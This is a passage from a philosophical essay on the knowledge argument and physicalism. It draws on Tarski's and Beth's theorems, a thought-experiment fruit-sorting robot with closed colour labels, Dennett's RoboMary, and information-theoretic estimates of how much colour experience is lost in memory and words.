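where p is pressure, V is volume, N is the number of molecules and E is their average kinetic energy. The gas law that they want to explain is pV = NkT, where T is temperature and k is a constant. They can't reach it by mechanics alone, because the laws of mechanics do not mention temperature. They also need the bridge principle E = (3/2)kT. Substituting this for E gives ⅔N × (3/2)kT, which is NkT.

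This fact about proof applies to any new word, so it doesn't by itself show that nobody could reason from the brain to experience. For example, no formal proof leads from the story about Smith and Jones's Ford to the conclusion that Smith lacks knowledge. Readers still reach that conclusion because they understand the word "knowledge", and their understanding serves as a bridge principle. Reasoning from the retina to the look of a tomato would also require a bridge principle, but philosophers disagree about whether understanding the words could be enough to supply it.

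We can now make the proponent's claim more precise. Only trivial derivations and translations are possible between two vocabularies if no bridge principles connect them. Defining every term of one vocabulary in the other makes both derivation and translation possible. Derivation without translation requires bridge principles weaker than definitions, and the concept of truth provides some.

### Truth in arithmetic

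Each sentence of arithmetic is either true or false of the natural numbers. "There is no largest prime" is true, and "2 + 2 = 5" is false. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences.

A formula about numbers can pick out sentences by means of a code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes the method, which the logician Kurt Gödel invented. The method assigns a number to each symbol, then combines the numbers of the symbols in a sentence into a single code number. A mechanical procedure can convert a sentence to its code number and back. A formula *defines* a set of numbers if it is true of those numbers and no others. For example, "there is a y such that x = y + y" defines the set of even numbers. Much longer formulas define the set of code numbers of grammatical sentences, and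 the set of code numbers of sentences that follow from a given list of axioms.

To show that none does, logicians first prove the diagonal lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* bases the proof on substituting a number into a formula. Let A(x) be any formula of arithmetic.

1. Take a formula B(x) and substitute its own code number, b, for x. The result is a sentence, B(b). Let d(b) be the code number of that sentence. Getting from b to d(b) is a mechanical calculation, so arithmetic can express it.
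2. Let C(x) be the formula A(d(x)), and let c be its code number.
3. Let D be the sentence C(c), which is the same as A(d(c)). Since d(c) is the code number of C(c), it is the code number of D itself. So D is true if and only if the formula A is true of D's own code number.

Suppose that a formula Tr(x) defined truth. Using "not Tr(x)" as A(x), one would get a sentence L that is true if and only if Tr is not true of L's code number. But Tr would be true of L's code number if and only if L were true. So L would be true if and only if it were not true, which is impossible, and therefore no such formula exists.

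One can still add the word "true" to arithmetic as a new primitive, along with a bridge principle for each sentence, such as "'2 + 2 = 4' is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4". From any sentence of arithmetic, one can then derive that the sentence is true. But no arithmetical formula can replace "true" everywhere it occurs, for example in "Every sentence that follows from these axioms is true". The proponent is therefore right that derivation without translation is possible.

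A richer language can define arithmetical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains how Tarski did this. He first gave rules for when a formula holds for given values of its variables. "F and G" holds if F and G both hold for those values. "For all x, G" holds if G holds for every value of x while the other values stay the same. These rules explain longer formulas in terms of shorter ones, just as the rules for addition explain larger sums in terms of smaller ones. In set theory, one can turn them into a definition in the same way, by saying that there is a relation that obeys them all. Arithmetic cannot do this because it lacks a general way to talk about infinite sets. Set theory cannot define truth for its own sentences, since the argument about L also applies to it.

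Defining truth is also different from being able to prove every truth. Suppose a computer program could list true axioms from which every true sentence of arithmetic followed. A sentence of arithmetic would then be true exactly when it followed from them, so the arithmetical formula for "follows from these axioms" would define truth. Tarski's theorem rules this out, so any list of true axioms that a program can produce leaves some arithmetical truths unproved, even if it includes the axioms of set theory. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first reached his incompleteness results by noticing that a system cannot define truth for its own language.

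The numbers determine more truths than anyone could derive from a list of axioms that a computer could produce. This doesn't explain Mary's ignorance, because the story gives her every physical truth rather than a limited list.

### Beth's theorem and the even numbers

Tarski's theorem is encouraging for physicalists who believe that the physical facts determine the mental facts but that nobody can define mental terms in physical ones. A theorem that Evert Beth published in 1953 is less encouraging, and *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (Van Benthem, 2026) explains how it bears on their position.

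A *model* of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's sentences are true. A theory *implicitly defines* a term P if any two of its models that agree on everything else also agree on what P applies to. This closely resembles what philosophers mean when they say that the mental supervenes on the physical. A theory *explicitly defines* P if it implies a sentence of the form

for every x, P(x) if and only if φ(x),

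where φ is a formula that does not contain P.

An explicit definition of P fixes what P applies to. Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range over the individual things a theory is about but not over their properties. If a first-order theory fixes P in all its models, it also implies an explicit definition of P. So if the physical facts fixed the mental facts in every model of a first-order theory of the world, the theory would also imply a definition of each mental term in physical terms. Butterfield describes this as the collapse of supervenience into reduction, and complains that philosophers have neglected it.

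The even numbers are an example of why the words "all its models" are important. Suppose a language has only 0 and "the successor of", and we add the word "even" with two axioms: 0 is even, and the successor of a number is even if and only if the number is not. Among the natural numbers, these axioms determine which numbers are even, but no formula that uses only 0 and successor defines the even numbers.

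To see why, suppose that φ(x) did. Then φ would switch between holding and not holding at every step along the natural numbers. But the first-order sentences true of the natural numbers are also true in *non-standard models*, which have extra elements after all the ordinary numbers. Here, the extra elements form chains that are endless in both directions. Sliding a whole chain along by one step changes nothing that 0 and successor can express. So φ must hold of an element on the chain if and only if it holds of the next one, and therefore cannot switch at every step.

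This is consistent with Beth's theorem, because the axioms do not fix "even" in the non-standard models, where the alternation can start in either of two ways on each extra chain. "Even" becomes definable if the language includes addition, since x is even if x = y + y for some y. It is also definable in second-order logic, where one can speak of properties in general. There, x is even if it has some property that 0 has and that switches at every step. Van Benthem points out that one can routinely extract explicit definitions from implicit ones in this way, and thinks such a "reduction" seems harmless.

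### Determination without reduction

Donald Davidson was one of the first to use these results in the philosophy of mind. In *Mental Events*, he holds that two events cannot be alike in all physical respects but differ mentally. He denies that this lets us reduce mental terms to physical ones by law or definition. He compares mental terms to the phrase "true in L", added to a language L that has a physical vocabulary and enough mathematics to describe its own sentences. One can pick out each true sentence individually in L, but no predicate of L, however complex, applies to all the true sentences and nothing else. Similarly, Davidson thinks, one can pick out each mental event in physical terms, but no physical predicate is bound by law to apply to the same events as a mental one.

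Davidson warns readers not to strain the comparison with Tarski. Tarski proved his theorem, whereas Davidson says his own case for irreducibility does not deserve to be called a proof. As far as anyone knows, there may be only finitely many events of a given mental kind, and a long, unilluminating list of them would then be a physical predicate that applied to exactly those events. Davidson accepts that such matching predicates may exist and denies only that the match could be a strict law. The comparison also weakens if everything is finite, because *The Concept of Truth in a Finite Universe* (Raatikainen, 2000) shows that a language can then, in a definite sense, define its own truth.

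His reason for denying it has little to do with Tarski. Suppose we try to define, without using mental terms, a man's belief that there is life on Mars. We might start with his saying "Yes" when asked, but this shows that he believes it only if he understands English, made the sound on purpose and meant it as an answer. Each time we repair the definition, we need another mental term. This argument is persuasive for beliefs, but it less clearly applies to how a tomato looks. For Davidson, what distinguishes the mental is being directed at something, as a belief is about Mars, rather than being subjective.

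Hellman and Thompson address Beth's theorem directly in *Physicalism* (1975). As Butterfield explains their argument, physicalists want to say what is fixed in every scientifically possible situation, and they can reasonably exclude non-standard models from these situations. If the theory mentions numbers, it should mean the ordinary ones. The remaining models are not all the models of any first-order theory of this kind, so Beth's theorem does not apply to them. Physical facts could then determine mental facts without defining mental terms, just as 0 and successor determine which ordinary numbers are even but do not define "even".

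In a second paper, in 1977, they gave three examples. The first is truth in arithmetic. The second is John Addison's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines the class of all sets that formulas of arithmetic can define. The third comes from physics. If two closed systems of particles match in all microscopic respects, they will also match in their large-scale behaviour, so their entropy will rise at the same times. But physicists cannot define entropy in terms of a microscopic theory that lacks measure theory, the branch of mathematics needed to assign sizes to regions of possible states.

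Butterfield accepts the argument about non-standard models but doubts that physicalists need it. Beth's theorem sets no limit on the length of definitions, and nobody can rule out a billion-page physical definition of some mental term. Physicalists can therefore say that such definitions may exist and that "reduction" should mean something shorter and more useful. Van Benthem similarly suggests that a reduction constrains us only if we, or others, can grasp and use it.

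Butterfield's more serious complaint is that Hellman and Thompson do not specify which respects the phrase "in all microscopic respects" covers. Suppose that chemists found a force that acts only among large numbers of particles. Two systems could then match in every respect that physicists now recognise and still behave differently. Physicists would probably develop a theory of the new force and say that large-scale behaviour depends on the physical facts after all. If philosophers can count new facts as physical whenever they need to, the claim that the physical facts determine everything else is trivial. Likewise, the claim that two physically identical people must have the same experiences is definite only if one specifies in advance what counts as physical.

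Determination comes closer to reduction if definitions may be infinitely long. In *Supervenience and Infinitary Logic* (2018), Glanzberg discusses a well-known argument for this by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. In outline, if one takes every complete physical condition that is sufficient for seeing red and joins them all with "or", the resulting description applies to exactly the people who see red. One can define the even numbers in the same way, as the numbers that are 0 or 2 or 4 and so on. Logicians routinely study infinitely long formulas, though some philosophers find the infinity itself troubling. The argument works only if the language can state each condition and join them all, and allowing infinitely long formulas does not guarantee this. As Butterfield notes, Beth's theorem fails for languages with such formulas, so a theory in one of these languages can fix a term without defining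 it. In *Supervenience Arguments under Relaxed Assumptions* (2009), Schmitt and Schroeder report that Kim and Jackson each argued that a suitable form of supervenience is sufficient for reduction.

Whether one can do without the infinity depends on the case. In an infinite row of switches, whether at least one switch is on depends entirely on the switches, but no finite combination of statements about individual switches is equivalent to "at least one switch is on", because any such combination leaves some switches out. *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation* (Dewar 2019) shows that in simple theories built from such yes-or-no statements, certain topological constraints on supervenience guarantee reducibility. No one knows whether the dependence of experience on the brain meets anything like these constraints.

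### Mary's mathematics

Arithmetical truth shows that one set of facts can fix another that cannot be defined in the vocabulary of the first. This helps physicalists defend the claim that the physical facts fix everything about experience even though no physical vocabulary can express it. Someone who rejects that claim as contradictory needs a further argument.

However, it does not explain what Mary is missing. In each of Hellman and Thompson's examples, adding the right mathematics, such as set theory or measure theory, closes the gap, and Mary can have as much mathematics as she likes. No matter how rich her language is, it cannot define truth for that language as a whole. But a lecturer could teach her that concept over a black-and-white television by giving her Tarski's rules and some examples. She would not need a new kind of experience to understand it, and nobody has devised a lesson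 of that sort for how red looks.

A definition would not give Mary what she needs either. Suppose her library contains a physical definition of "sees red", either Kim's infinite one or one that runs to a billion pages. She could use it to work out exactly who is seeing red, but she already knew enough to do that. Logicians require only that the two sides of a definition apply to the same things. Jackson's opponents can give Mary such a definition without giving her any idea of how red looks, and his supporters gain little by proving that none exists.

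We also understand how numbers determine arithmetical truth better than we understand how brain states determine experience. Anyone who follows Tarski's rules can see why the numbers settle whether each arithmetical sentence is true. The rules start from simple sums, which the numbers settle directly, and work up to longer sentences one step at a time. The argument about L then shows why no arithmetical formula can define arithmetical truth. We have no comparable rules that lead from the state of someone's brain to what it is like to be in that state, which is why Thomas Nagel thought that we did not yet understand how physicalism could be true.

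## A machine that reports its own sensor states

Nobody yet knows the complete rules by which a human brain turns light into the sentence "It looks red", but we can know them for a robot because someone wrote its program. Philosophers and computer scientists have described several machines that would have as much difficulty describing their own sensor states in physical terms as people have describing the look of a tomato. We can see exactly where the difficulty comes from in such a machine.

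### A robot with closed labels

Suppose a robot sorts fruit. Its camera measures the light from each surface in three bands, of long, medium and short wavelengths, and gives each band a number from 0 to 255. A vision module converts the three numbers into a single label and passes it to a reasoning module. To the designer, the labels are numbers such as 7041 and 7386. The reasoning module can do only three things with a label:

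- compare it with another label, to find out whether they are the same
- store it under a name, such as "tomato"
- recall it by that name.

The reasoning module cannot recover the number or the measurements behind a label. But when the vision module reports a shape, such as a triangle, it passes on a list of sides and angles, and the reasoning module can read every item.

The robot uses general rules to answer questions, and none of them mentions colour. If someone asks how two things differ, it compares their parts and prints any differences it finds. If the things differ but have no parts it can read, it prints that it can't describe the difference. It adds "obviously" to any answer that took a single comparison.

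Someone now puts a tomato and a lime in front of the camera and asks how their colours differ. The designer can derive the answer in advance:

1. The tomato produces the readings 210, 50 and 40. The long-wave band accounts for 210 out of 300, or 70%. The vision module issues label 7041 whenever this share exceeds 60%.
2. The lime produces 90, 165 and 45. The medium-wave band accounts for 55%, and the module issues label 7386 whenever that share exceeds 50%.
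3. The reasoning module compares the labels and finds that they differ. This takes one comparison.
4. It looks for parts of the labels and finds none. It therefore prints "They obviously differ, but I can't describe the difference."

Given a triangle and a square, the same rules would make the robot print that one has three sides and the other has four. So the designer did not have to write a special sentence about colours to make the robot talk as people do.

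If the robot is then given a complete manual of its own hardware and program, it can derive that any robot of its model facing a ripe tomato holds label 7041. But it cannot derive that *this* label, the one that just came from the camera, is 7041, because the manual gives "7041" as text and the robot can compare a label only with another label. The robot needs an operation that compares labels with text, rather than another premise, and this limit involves nothing as deep as Tarski's theorem. The designer can inspect both the label and the manual, and so can easily translate the robot's "this" as "label 7041".

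The robot can reach the same conclusion indirectly. It can identify the tomato by its shape, look up tomatoes in the manual, and infer that this label must be 7041. Marianna learned in much the same way which of her slides matched the sky. But nothing about the label would confirm the inference. If the designer swapped 7041 and 7386 throughout the vision module, the stored records and the manual, the robot's answers about fruit would stay the same.

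This machine could have either discontinuity without the other. The vision module loses information, since a reading of 180, 60 and 50 also produces label 7041. The designer could prevent this by giving each of the 16,777,216 possible readings its own label, but the reasoning module still could not read the numbers behind the labels. Alternatively, the designer could keep the coarse labels and let the reasoning module read their numbers. The robot could then translate its labels, but they would still leave out much of what the camera measured.

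Human colour vision is richer than the robot's, which cannot even detect that orange is closer to red than to blue. Dennett argues that colour experiences are complex and tied to many dispositions and expectations that we usually fail to notice. He imagines a man who wakes up with all his emotional reactions to colours inverted, though he still names and sorts colours correctly. If the robot could also measure how similar two labels are, it could chart its labels by similarity and compare that chart with one in the manual. If the charts matched in only one way, it could work out which label was 7041 without recognising any fruit. So labels become less closed as the system gains access to the relations among them.

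### Symbols with nothing inside

The computer scientist Gary Drescher makes a similar comparison in his book *Good and Real* (2006). In the programming language Lisp, a program can generate a new symbol, called a *gensym*. The program can check whether two variables hold the same gensym, but a gensym has no parts or properties for it to examine. Drescher suggests that our experience of red is like this. We recognise red when we see it again and can tell it from green, but introspection does not reveal what makes the difference, because it has no access to the underlying machinery in the brain.

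This explains why people can't describe red to someone who has never seen it, but not why they think there is something to describe. A programmer who meets two gensyms does not suspect that they have hidden qualities. McDermott (2014), in *The Logic of Qualia*, attributes the belief to how the brain compares colours. He thinks it uses numbers, or levels of neural activity, that people can't introspect. People still want to account for how they tell colours apart, so they suppose, wrongly in his view, that each sensation has an intrinsic quality and that they compare those qualities.

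The designer can add this step to the fruit robot by giving it the rule that things differ only if one has a property that the other lacks. The robot will then infer that the tomato's label has a property that the lime's label lacks and, since it finds no parts in either label, that this property is simple. It now has a theory of qualia, and the designer can explain each step that led to it. The theory is wrong about the labels, which differ only in their numbers. McDermott similarly thinks that what Mary learns on her release is a fiction that she cannot help believing.

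### Concepts that only one system can apply

The designer chose the fruit robot's labels, but in *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley consider machines that develop their own categories for their internal states. Such a machine has internal monitors and a self-organising program that gradually groups the monitors' readings without anyone telling it which groups to form. What each category means to the machine then depends on its other categories and on the history that produced them.

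Suppose two machines, A and B, each have categories for the states that their own monitors detect. Sloman and Chrisley argue that A cannot share its categories with B, even if the machines have the same design and identical histories, because A's monitors are not connected to B. A can ask whether B has a category that relates to B as A's category relates to A, but it makes no sense for A to ask whether B is in *this* state. The machines can still share "red" as a word for the surfaces of tomatoes, because both can point their cameras at a tomato.

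A scientist can still explain the machines. In slides from 2004, Sloman points out that a biologist can describe in English what a dancing bee communicates to other bees, but cannot express it in English. Likewise, someone can explain how a creature thinks about its own consciousness without using the creature's concepts.

Sloman and Chrisley claim that A and B cannot share their concepts, but if the two machines are exactly alike, A's concept differs from B's only in belonging to A, just as my "here" differs from yours. Mary, by contrast, wanted to know something that everyone with normal colour vision knows, and Sloman and Chrisley allow A to ask about the corresponding type of state in B. Their argument therefore explains why such concepts are private better than it explains why Mary needed to leave her room.

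Aydede and Güzeldere, in *Consciousness, Intentionality, and Intelligence*, try to explain why she did. They think Mary learns something factual, but that it is a fact she already knew under its scientific description, which she now grasps through a new concept. They describe how she acquires that concept as a chain, in which each item depends on the one to its left:

redness ← experience of red ← RED ← EXPR

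*Redness* is a complicated physical property of surfaces, but the experience of red represents it as simple. People with normal vision apply the concept *RED* to tomatoes and the concept *EXPR* to their own experience of red. They form RED from the experience without using any other concept, so it inherits the experience's apparent simplicity.

An experience carries a great deal of information at once, in what Aydede and Güzeldere call analog form, and a concept extracts a small part of it in digital form. The fruit robot does something similar when it replaces three readings with one label. Experiences also respond to what is present, whereas people can use the concept of red when nothing red is around, for example when planning to buy tomatoes.

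EXPR requires one more mechanism. People have many sensory channels, and which ones are active at a given moment is itself information. Aydede and Güzeldere suggest that the brain monitors this activity and combines the result with the concept the active channel is producing. The monitor adds very little of its own, which would explain why people who try to examine their experience of a tomato seem to find only the tomato's redness.

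They admit that this mechanism is speculative. If it exists, it explains why "this experience is a certain brain state" still seems arbitrary even though people have long accepted that water is H2O. A chemist can show how H2O does everything we expect of water, but EXPR comes with no such expectations for a neuroscientist to explain. But the explanation concerns how people represent their experiences, so a dualist could accept all of it and still hold that the experiences themselves are not physical.

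### What closed labels are for

A designer might close the fruit robot's labels for no particular reason, but there would have to be a reason for closed states to evolve. In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, Schwarz (2019) argues that they solve a problem for any animal that keeps a model of the world in its head. When light strikes its eyes, the animal has to update the model. But the light causes only a pattern of activity in nerve cells, and different things can cause the same pattern, as a snake and a snake-shaped stick might.

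If the animal always concluded "snake", it would be wrong whenever it had put the stick there itself. AI engineers usually solve this problem by adding *sensor variables* to the model. A given stimulus always sets a sensor variable to the same value, whatever else the model contains. The system then uses probabilities to infer the state of the world from that value.

For example, let S be the value that a snake-like pattern produces. Suppose that a snake and a snake-like stick are equally likely to produce S and that nothing else does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a snake after S is

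P(snake) / (P(snake) + P(stick)).

Compare an animal in an unfamiliar patch of grass with one that has returned to a patch where it left such a stick (the numbers are only for illustration):

| In the grass | Unfamiliar patch, before S | After S | Familiar patch, before S | After S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Snake-like stick | 4% | 80% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Neither | 95% | 0% | 29.9% | 0% |

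Both animals become certain of S but draw different conclusions about the grass. Neither has to know what S is physically. If S involves the release of glutamate, an animal can be certain of S without having any beliefs about glutamate.

Schwarz calls propositions about sensor variables *imaginary*, by analogy with imaginary numbers, because they belong to an extra dimension of the model and are logically independent of everything else the model represents. If an animal with such a model learned to speak and became interested in philosophy, it would probably conclude that its experiences directly reveal a special kind of fact, and that no amount of physical information could settle what these facts are. Schwarz thinks we are in the same situation, and that there are no such special facts.

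An eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, could be in any of 10<sup>1,000,000</sup> states. No brain could store what each state implies, so it must first compress the input into features such as edges, shapes and colours. Schwarz suggests that the sensor variables describe this compressed version, and that the brain also has shortcuts from common inputs to their usual causes, since someone who sees a rock flying at her head should duck before she investigates where it came from. He can conceive of a world where looking at a red flower feels the way burning one's fingers feels here, but he finds it much stranger than a world with different laws of physics, perhaps because of these shortcuts.

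Schwarz does not conclude that people are mistaken when they say they are in pain. He imagines Bob, a purely physical creature with sensor variables, who burns his fingers and says the sentence his community uses in that situation. Schwarz is inclined to call the sentence true, because Bob used it correctly. In a strict sense, however, he thinks it is neither true nor false, because it does not represent the physical world as being any particular way, and there is no other world for it to represent. In a blog post about the paper, he adds that someone who gave every imaginary proposition a probability of zero would be unable to learn from perception. This is because Bayes' rule does not specify what to believe after an event that had been given a probability of zero.

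A reader of the post objected that the truths of mathematics do not describe the physical world either, yet are as true as anything. The reader also asked why Schwarz could not treat "I am in pain" like "There is a chair here", which no one can translate into a statement about particles but is still true because of what the particles are doing. These seem good objections to Schwarz's account of truth, but they do not undermine his account of sensor variables.

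That account has a more basic difficulty. Schwarz says he wants to explain why experience *seems* to have non-physical properties, not just why people are disposed to say it does. He shows that a system with sensor variables would treat some propositions as certain and as independent of physics, but his opponents would dispute whether this makes anything seem a certain way to the system.

### Opening the labels

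If closed labels are a product of design, a different design could open them. The simplest change to the fruit robot would be to add a table that gives the reasoning module the number of each label. In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell considers this sort of solution too arbitrary. The table could just as easily contain the wrong numbers, and the robot would accept them.

She proposes a computer with two kinds of file. A *descriptive file* describes one of the computer's possible internal states, and a *constituted file* contains the state itself. Suppose the state is a triangular pattern of active circuits, and the description lists which points of a grid are on and which are off. The computer can match the two files by their structure. If either changed without a corresponding change in the other, they would no longer match.

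Yetter-Chappell then imagines Mary*, a conscious person whose mind works like this. Like Mary, she has learned all of physical science in a colourless room. When she first sees red, she immediately judges that this experience is the brain state she has read about. If physicalism is true, her judgement is correct, and she makes it because it is correct. Yetter-Chappell argues that it is therefore knowledge, as independent of observation as our knowledge that 1 + 1 = 2. The gap between brain and experience would then be a quirk of human psychology rather than a gap even a perfect reasoner would find.

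Her argument assumes that physicalism is true and is directed at physicalists who think that no one could make the connection by reasoning alone. Mary* still has to see red before she has a constituted file to match, so she could not have worked out in her room how red would look, which Dennett's robot is supposed to be able to do.

### RoboMary

Dennett regards the belief that Mary would learn something as a prejudice that no one has supported with an argument. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005), he quotes the philosopher William Lycan, who replies that what it is like to see blue is ineffable, or at least very hard to put into words, and so cannot be deduced from scientific information. Dennett answers that Mary's case is about what is impossible, not what is difficult. He says that a few dozen words can convey what it is like to see a triangle and that a novelist may need a few thousand for Paris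 by moonlight, and he asks how we know that a few billion would not be enough for red.

Dennett compares red to the torn edge of a cardboard box. The edge is so irregular that the only practical way to identify its shape is to hold the other half of the box against it. The shape can be described, but it contains so much information that the description would be very long. The fruit robot has a different problem. Its manual describes label 7041 completely in a few lines, and a billion more words would not help the reasoning module open it. So red must be like the torn edge, and not like a closed label, for Dennett's point about length to show that Mary can succeed.

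RoboMary is a robot with complete physical knowledge. In the version that Dennett stresses most, someone has locked her colour system so that its registers can hold only shades of grey. Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, quotes Dennett's account of how she gets around this:

1. She looks at a ripe tomato, which appears grey to her, and records all the effects this has on the rest of her system. Dennett calls the result state A.
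2. She builds a model of herself with the colour system unlocked, and calculates the state that the tomato would have produced. This is state B.
3. She lists all the differences between A and B.
4. She adjusts herself until she is in state B.

State B is the condition that an experience of red would have left her in, with all the resulting memories and abilities to recognise and imagine red, but it is not itself an experience of red. Dennett concludes that she now knows what it is like for her to see red, although she has never seen it.

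Alter accepts that RoboMary knows, but denies that she deduced it. He illustrates the difference with two people who learn that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. One proves it from Euclid's axioms. The other gets a device from a future neuroscientist that puts her brain in the state of someone who knows the answer, but it works only if she first thinks about the axioms for a few seconds. Both know the sum, and both used the axioms, but only the first deduced it. RoboMary resembles the second.

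Dennett replied to an earlier version of this objection that it depends on "an improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other ways a knowledgeable person might enlighten herself. The distinction may well seem slight for a robot, which reasons by changing its registers and could also change them directly. But a deduction would give the answer to any robot that could follow it, and RoboMary's procedure does not. Suppose she gave all her notes to a robot that had never had a colour system. That robot could check every calculation in steps 1 to 3 and reach the same description of state B, but it could not take step 4, because it has no colour system to adjust.

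The fruit robot is another example of this. Suppose the designer blocks label 7041 so that the camera cannot produce it. The robot reads the manual, uses a maintenance tool to write 7041 into the record for "tomato", and recalls the record. When the designer removes the block, the robot recognises the colour of the first tomato it sees. It worked out from the manual which number to write, but it got the label by writing it.

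RoboMary does refute the idea that only someone who has seen red can know what seeing it is like. So does Swamp Mary, another of Dennett's characters. A bolt of lightning happens to rearrange her brain into the state that seeing a rose would have left it in. Aydede and Güzeldere say that Mary could not possibly have acquired EXPR without the experience, which seems too strong if Swamp Mary has it. But Alter points out that Jackson's argument requires only that nobody can deduce this knowledge from physical facts, not that experience is the only way to get it.

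Dennett describes another case that is harder to classify. Mary daydreams for hours and one day hits on what it is like to see red. She checks it against everything she knows, then picks the red circle out of three coloured ones on her first try. Dennett says this could show either that she can figure out what red is like without experiencing it, or that imagining red was itself the experience she needed. He thinks defenders of the argument who always choose the second interpretation win only by definition. That is a fair objection to anyone who counts every success as cheating. Alter's test avoids this objection because it concerns how she reached the answer, and a lucky daydream is not a deduction on either interpretation.

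Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, also thinks Dennett's reasoning fails, but attributes the failure to Dennett's functionalism. Beaton thinks the dispute depends on whether Dennett is right that there is no fact of the matter about what subjective experience consists in. If Dennett is right, there may be nothing for RoboMary to miss once she has all the right dispositions.

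### Whether the robot experiences anything

Being unable to express a state in physical terms is not by itself a reason to think that the state is non-physical. The fruit robot cannot translate its labels into physical terms because its designer left out an operation, but the labels are physical states of the machine. If the robot printed an argument that its labels are non-physical because it cannot translate them, the conclusion would be false. So our inability to express the look of red in physical terms does not by itself show that the look of red is non-physical. This point does not depend on any theory of consciousness.

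The robot example does not show that our own case is like the robot's. The designer could derive what the robot would print without considering whether there was anything it was like to be the robot. The robot would print the same sentence either way, so the sentence is not evidence that it has experiences. Good performance isn't evidence either, according to *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness*, which describes imaginary people who respond intelligently to sights and sounds without any visual or auditory sensations.

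We also cannot conclude that the robot has no experiences just because its theory about them is false. People can be wrong about what something is like and still be right that it exists. The robot's theory is false because it attributes to the labels simple, indescribable properties that they do not have. Dennett sometimes argues in a similar way that people have no qualia, because nothing in us has all the properties that philosophers attribute to qualia, such as being intrinsic, private and ineffable. Chrisley and Sloman (2016) observe that philosophers rarely state the last step of such arguments, let alone defend it.

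Most people would still say that the fruit robot experiences nothing, and they are probably right, but they need a reason other than its being made of physical parts. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) argues that any special objection to experience in machines must rest on a substantive difference between machines and human beings, since an objection to physical experience in general would apply to people as well. Among many other differences, the robot has only three colour readings, a handful of labels and no body that it needs to keep alive. The designer could remove any of these differences by building a more elaborate robot, but would need a bridge principle to know whether this had made it conscious.

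## Colour experience: what gets into words and measurements

The fruit robot's designer could work out exactly what each label left out, because the camera's readings were numbers. Nobody has such numbers for a person's experience of colour. But psychologists can compare the colour differences people can detect with the ones they remember and describe afterwards, and can test how much of the structure of colour experience people share.

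### A million shades and eleven words

People notice tiny differences between coloured surfaces that lie side by side. Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, reports that they can tell apart well over a million colours in this way, and Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, gives a figure of around ten million. When the surfaces appear one after the other, most observers can reliably tell apart only a few dozen colours, even in ideal conditions. English has just eleven basic colour words.

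Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues explain that researchers typically study memory for colour by showing someone a set of coloured circles or squares, waiting briefly, and asking what hue one of them had. The team found that people's memories are biased towards the best examples of basic colours, according to Neuroscience News' *Why It's Hard To Remember Colors*. For example, someone who has seen navy or cobalt tends to remember a more ordinary blue.

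In 1995, the philosopher Diana Raffman based an argument on this difference between seeing and remembering. Suppose a shopper holds two red paint cards together and sees that they differ. A minute later she finds one on the floor and can't tell which it is. Having a concept of a shade seems to require being able to recognise it again, so she has no concept of either shade, although she experienced both. Roden's *Nature's Dark Domain* uses such fine discriminations, which Thomas Metzinger calls "Raffman Qualia", as an example of experience that people cannot fully grasp by reflecting on it. If this is right, the shopper's first-person description is incomplete even before anyone compares it with her brain.

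Mandik answers that the shopper can combine concepts she already has. She might think of one card as the darker of the two, or as more orange than blood-red, and there is no obvious limit to such combinations. Papineau doubts that she experienced the exact shades. He suggests that the visual system puts a single surface into one of perhaps a hundred categories (the number is only his illustration), and that a separate process registers how neighbouring surfaces differ. Both cards would then look simply red, one darker than the other, so a pair of slightly different oranges could look exactly like another such pair further along the scale.

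The counts cannot settle this dispute, because people would fail to match colours after a delay whether they had experienced the fine detail and lost it or had never experienced it. Papineau thinks that the answer depends on how the brain is organised and that even introspection does not easily reveal it.

### The loss in bits

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states*, treat the loss as a quantity. They measure the richness of an experience by its *entropy*, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions one would have to ask to find out which of the possible experiences it is. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

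H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

For N equally likely values this is log₂ N, so eight equally likely colours carry 3 bits. The *ineffability* of X, given a description Y, is the uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y:

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y),

where I(X;Y) is the information that X and Y share.

Suppose a person can experience a million equally likely shades, can recognise 36 groups of them after a delay, and has eleven words for them. Real colour categories are unequal, so the figures below are only illustrative. If the groups are equal in size and the words cover equal ranges, the losses are as follows.

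| What is available | Colours distinguished | Bits carried | Bits lost | Shades left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experience itself | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory after a delay | 36 | 5.2 | 14.8 | about 27,800 |
| A basic colour word | 11 | 3.5 | 16.5 | about 90,900 |

If Papineau's figure of a hundred categories were correct, the experience of a single surface would carry only 6.6 bits, and describing it with a basic colour word would lose 3.2 of them.

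Ji and colleagues explain the loss by how brain activity changes over time. The activity of N neurons at a given moment can be represented as a point in N-dimensional space, and its change over time as a path through that space. Some states, called *attractors*, draw in every path that comes near enough, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. An attractor can last long enough for other parts of the brain to use it. Since each path ends in one attractor or another, a simple symbol such as a word is enough to identify which one.

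The cost is that many paths end in the same place. Let X be the path and A the attractor where it ends. The path determines the attractor, so

H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A).

H(X|A) is greater than zero because knowing the attractor does not tell us which path led there, so A carries less information than X. Ji and colleagues suppose that only A reaches the processes responsible for speech and long-term memory. A verbal report then loses at least as much information as A does, because no later stage can restore what an earlier one lost.

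Some evidence, much of it from animals, suggests that brains work like this. In the auditory cortex of mice, small groups of neurons have one to three distinct patterns of activity and jump between them. A simple program could identify sounds with 86.2% accuracy from these patterns alone and 87.3% from the full activity, so a brain can apparently discard much of the detail and keep most of what it needs.

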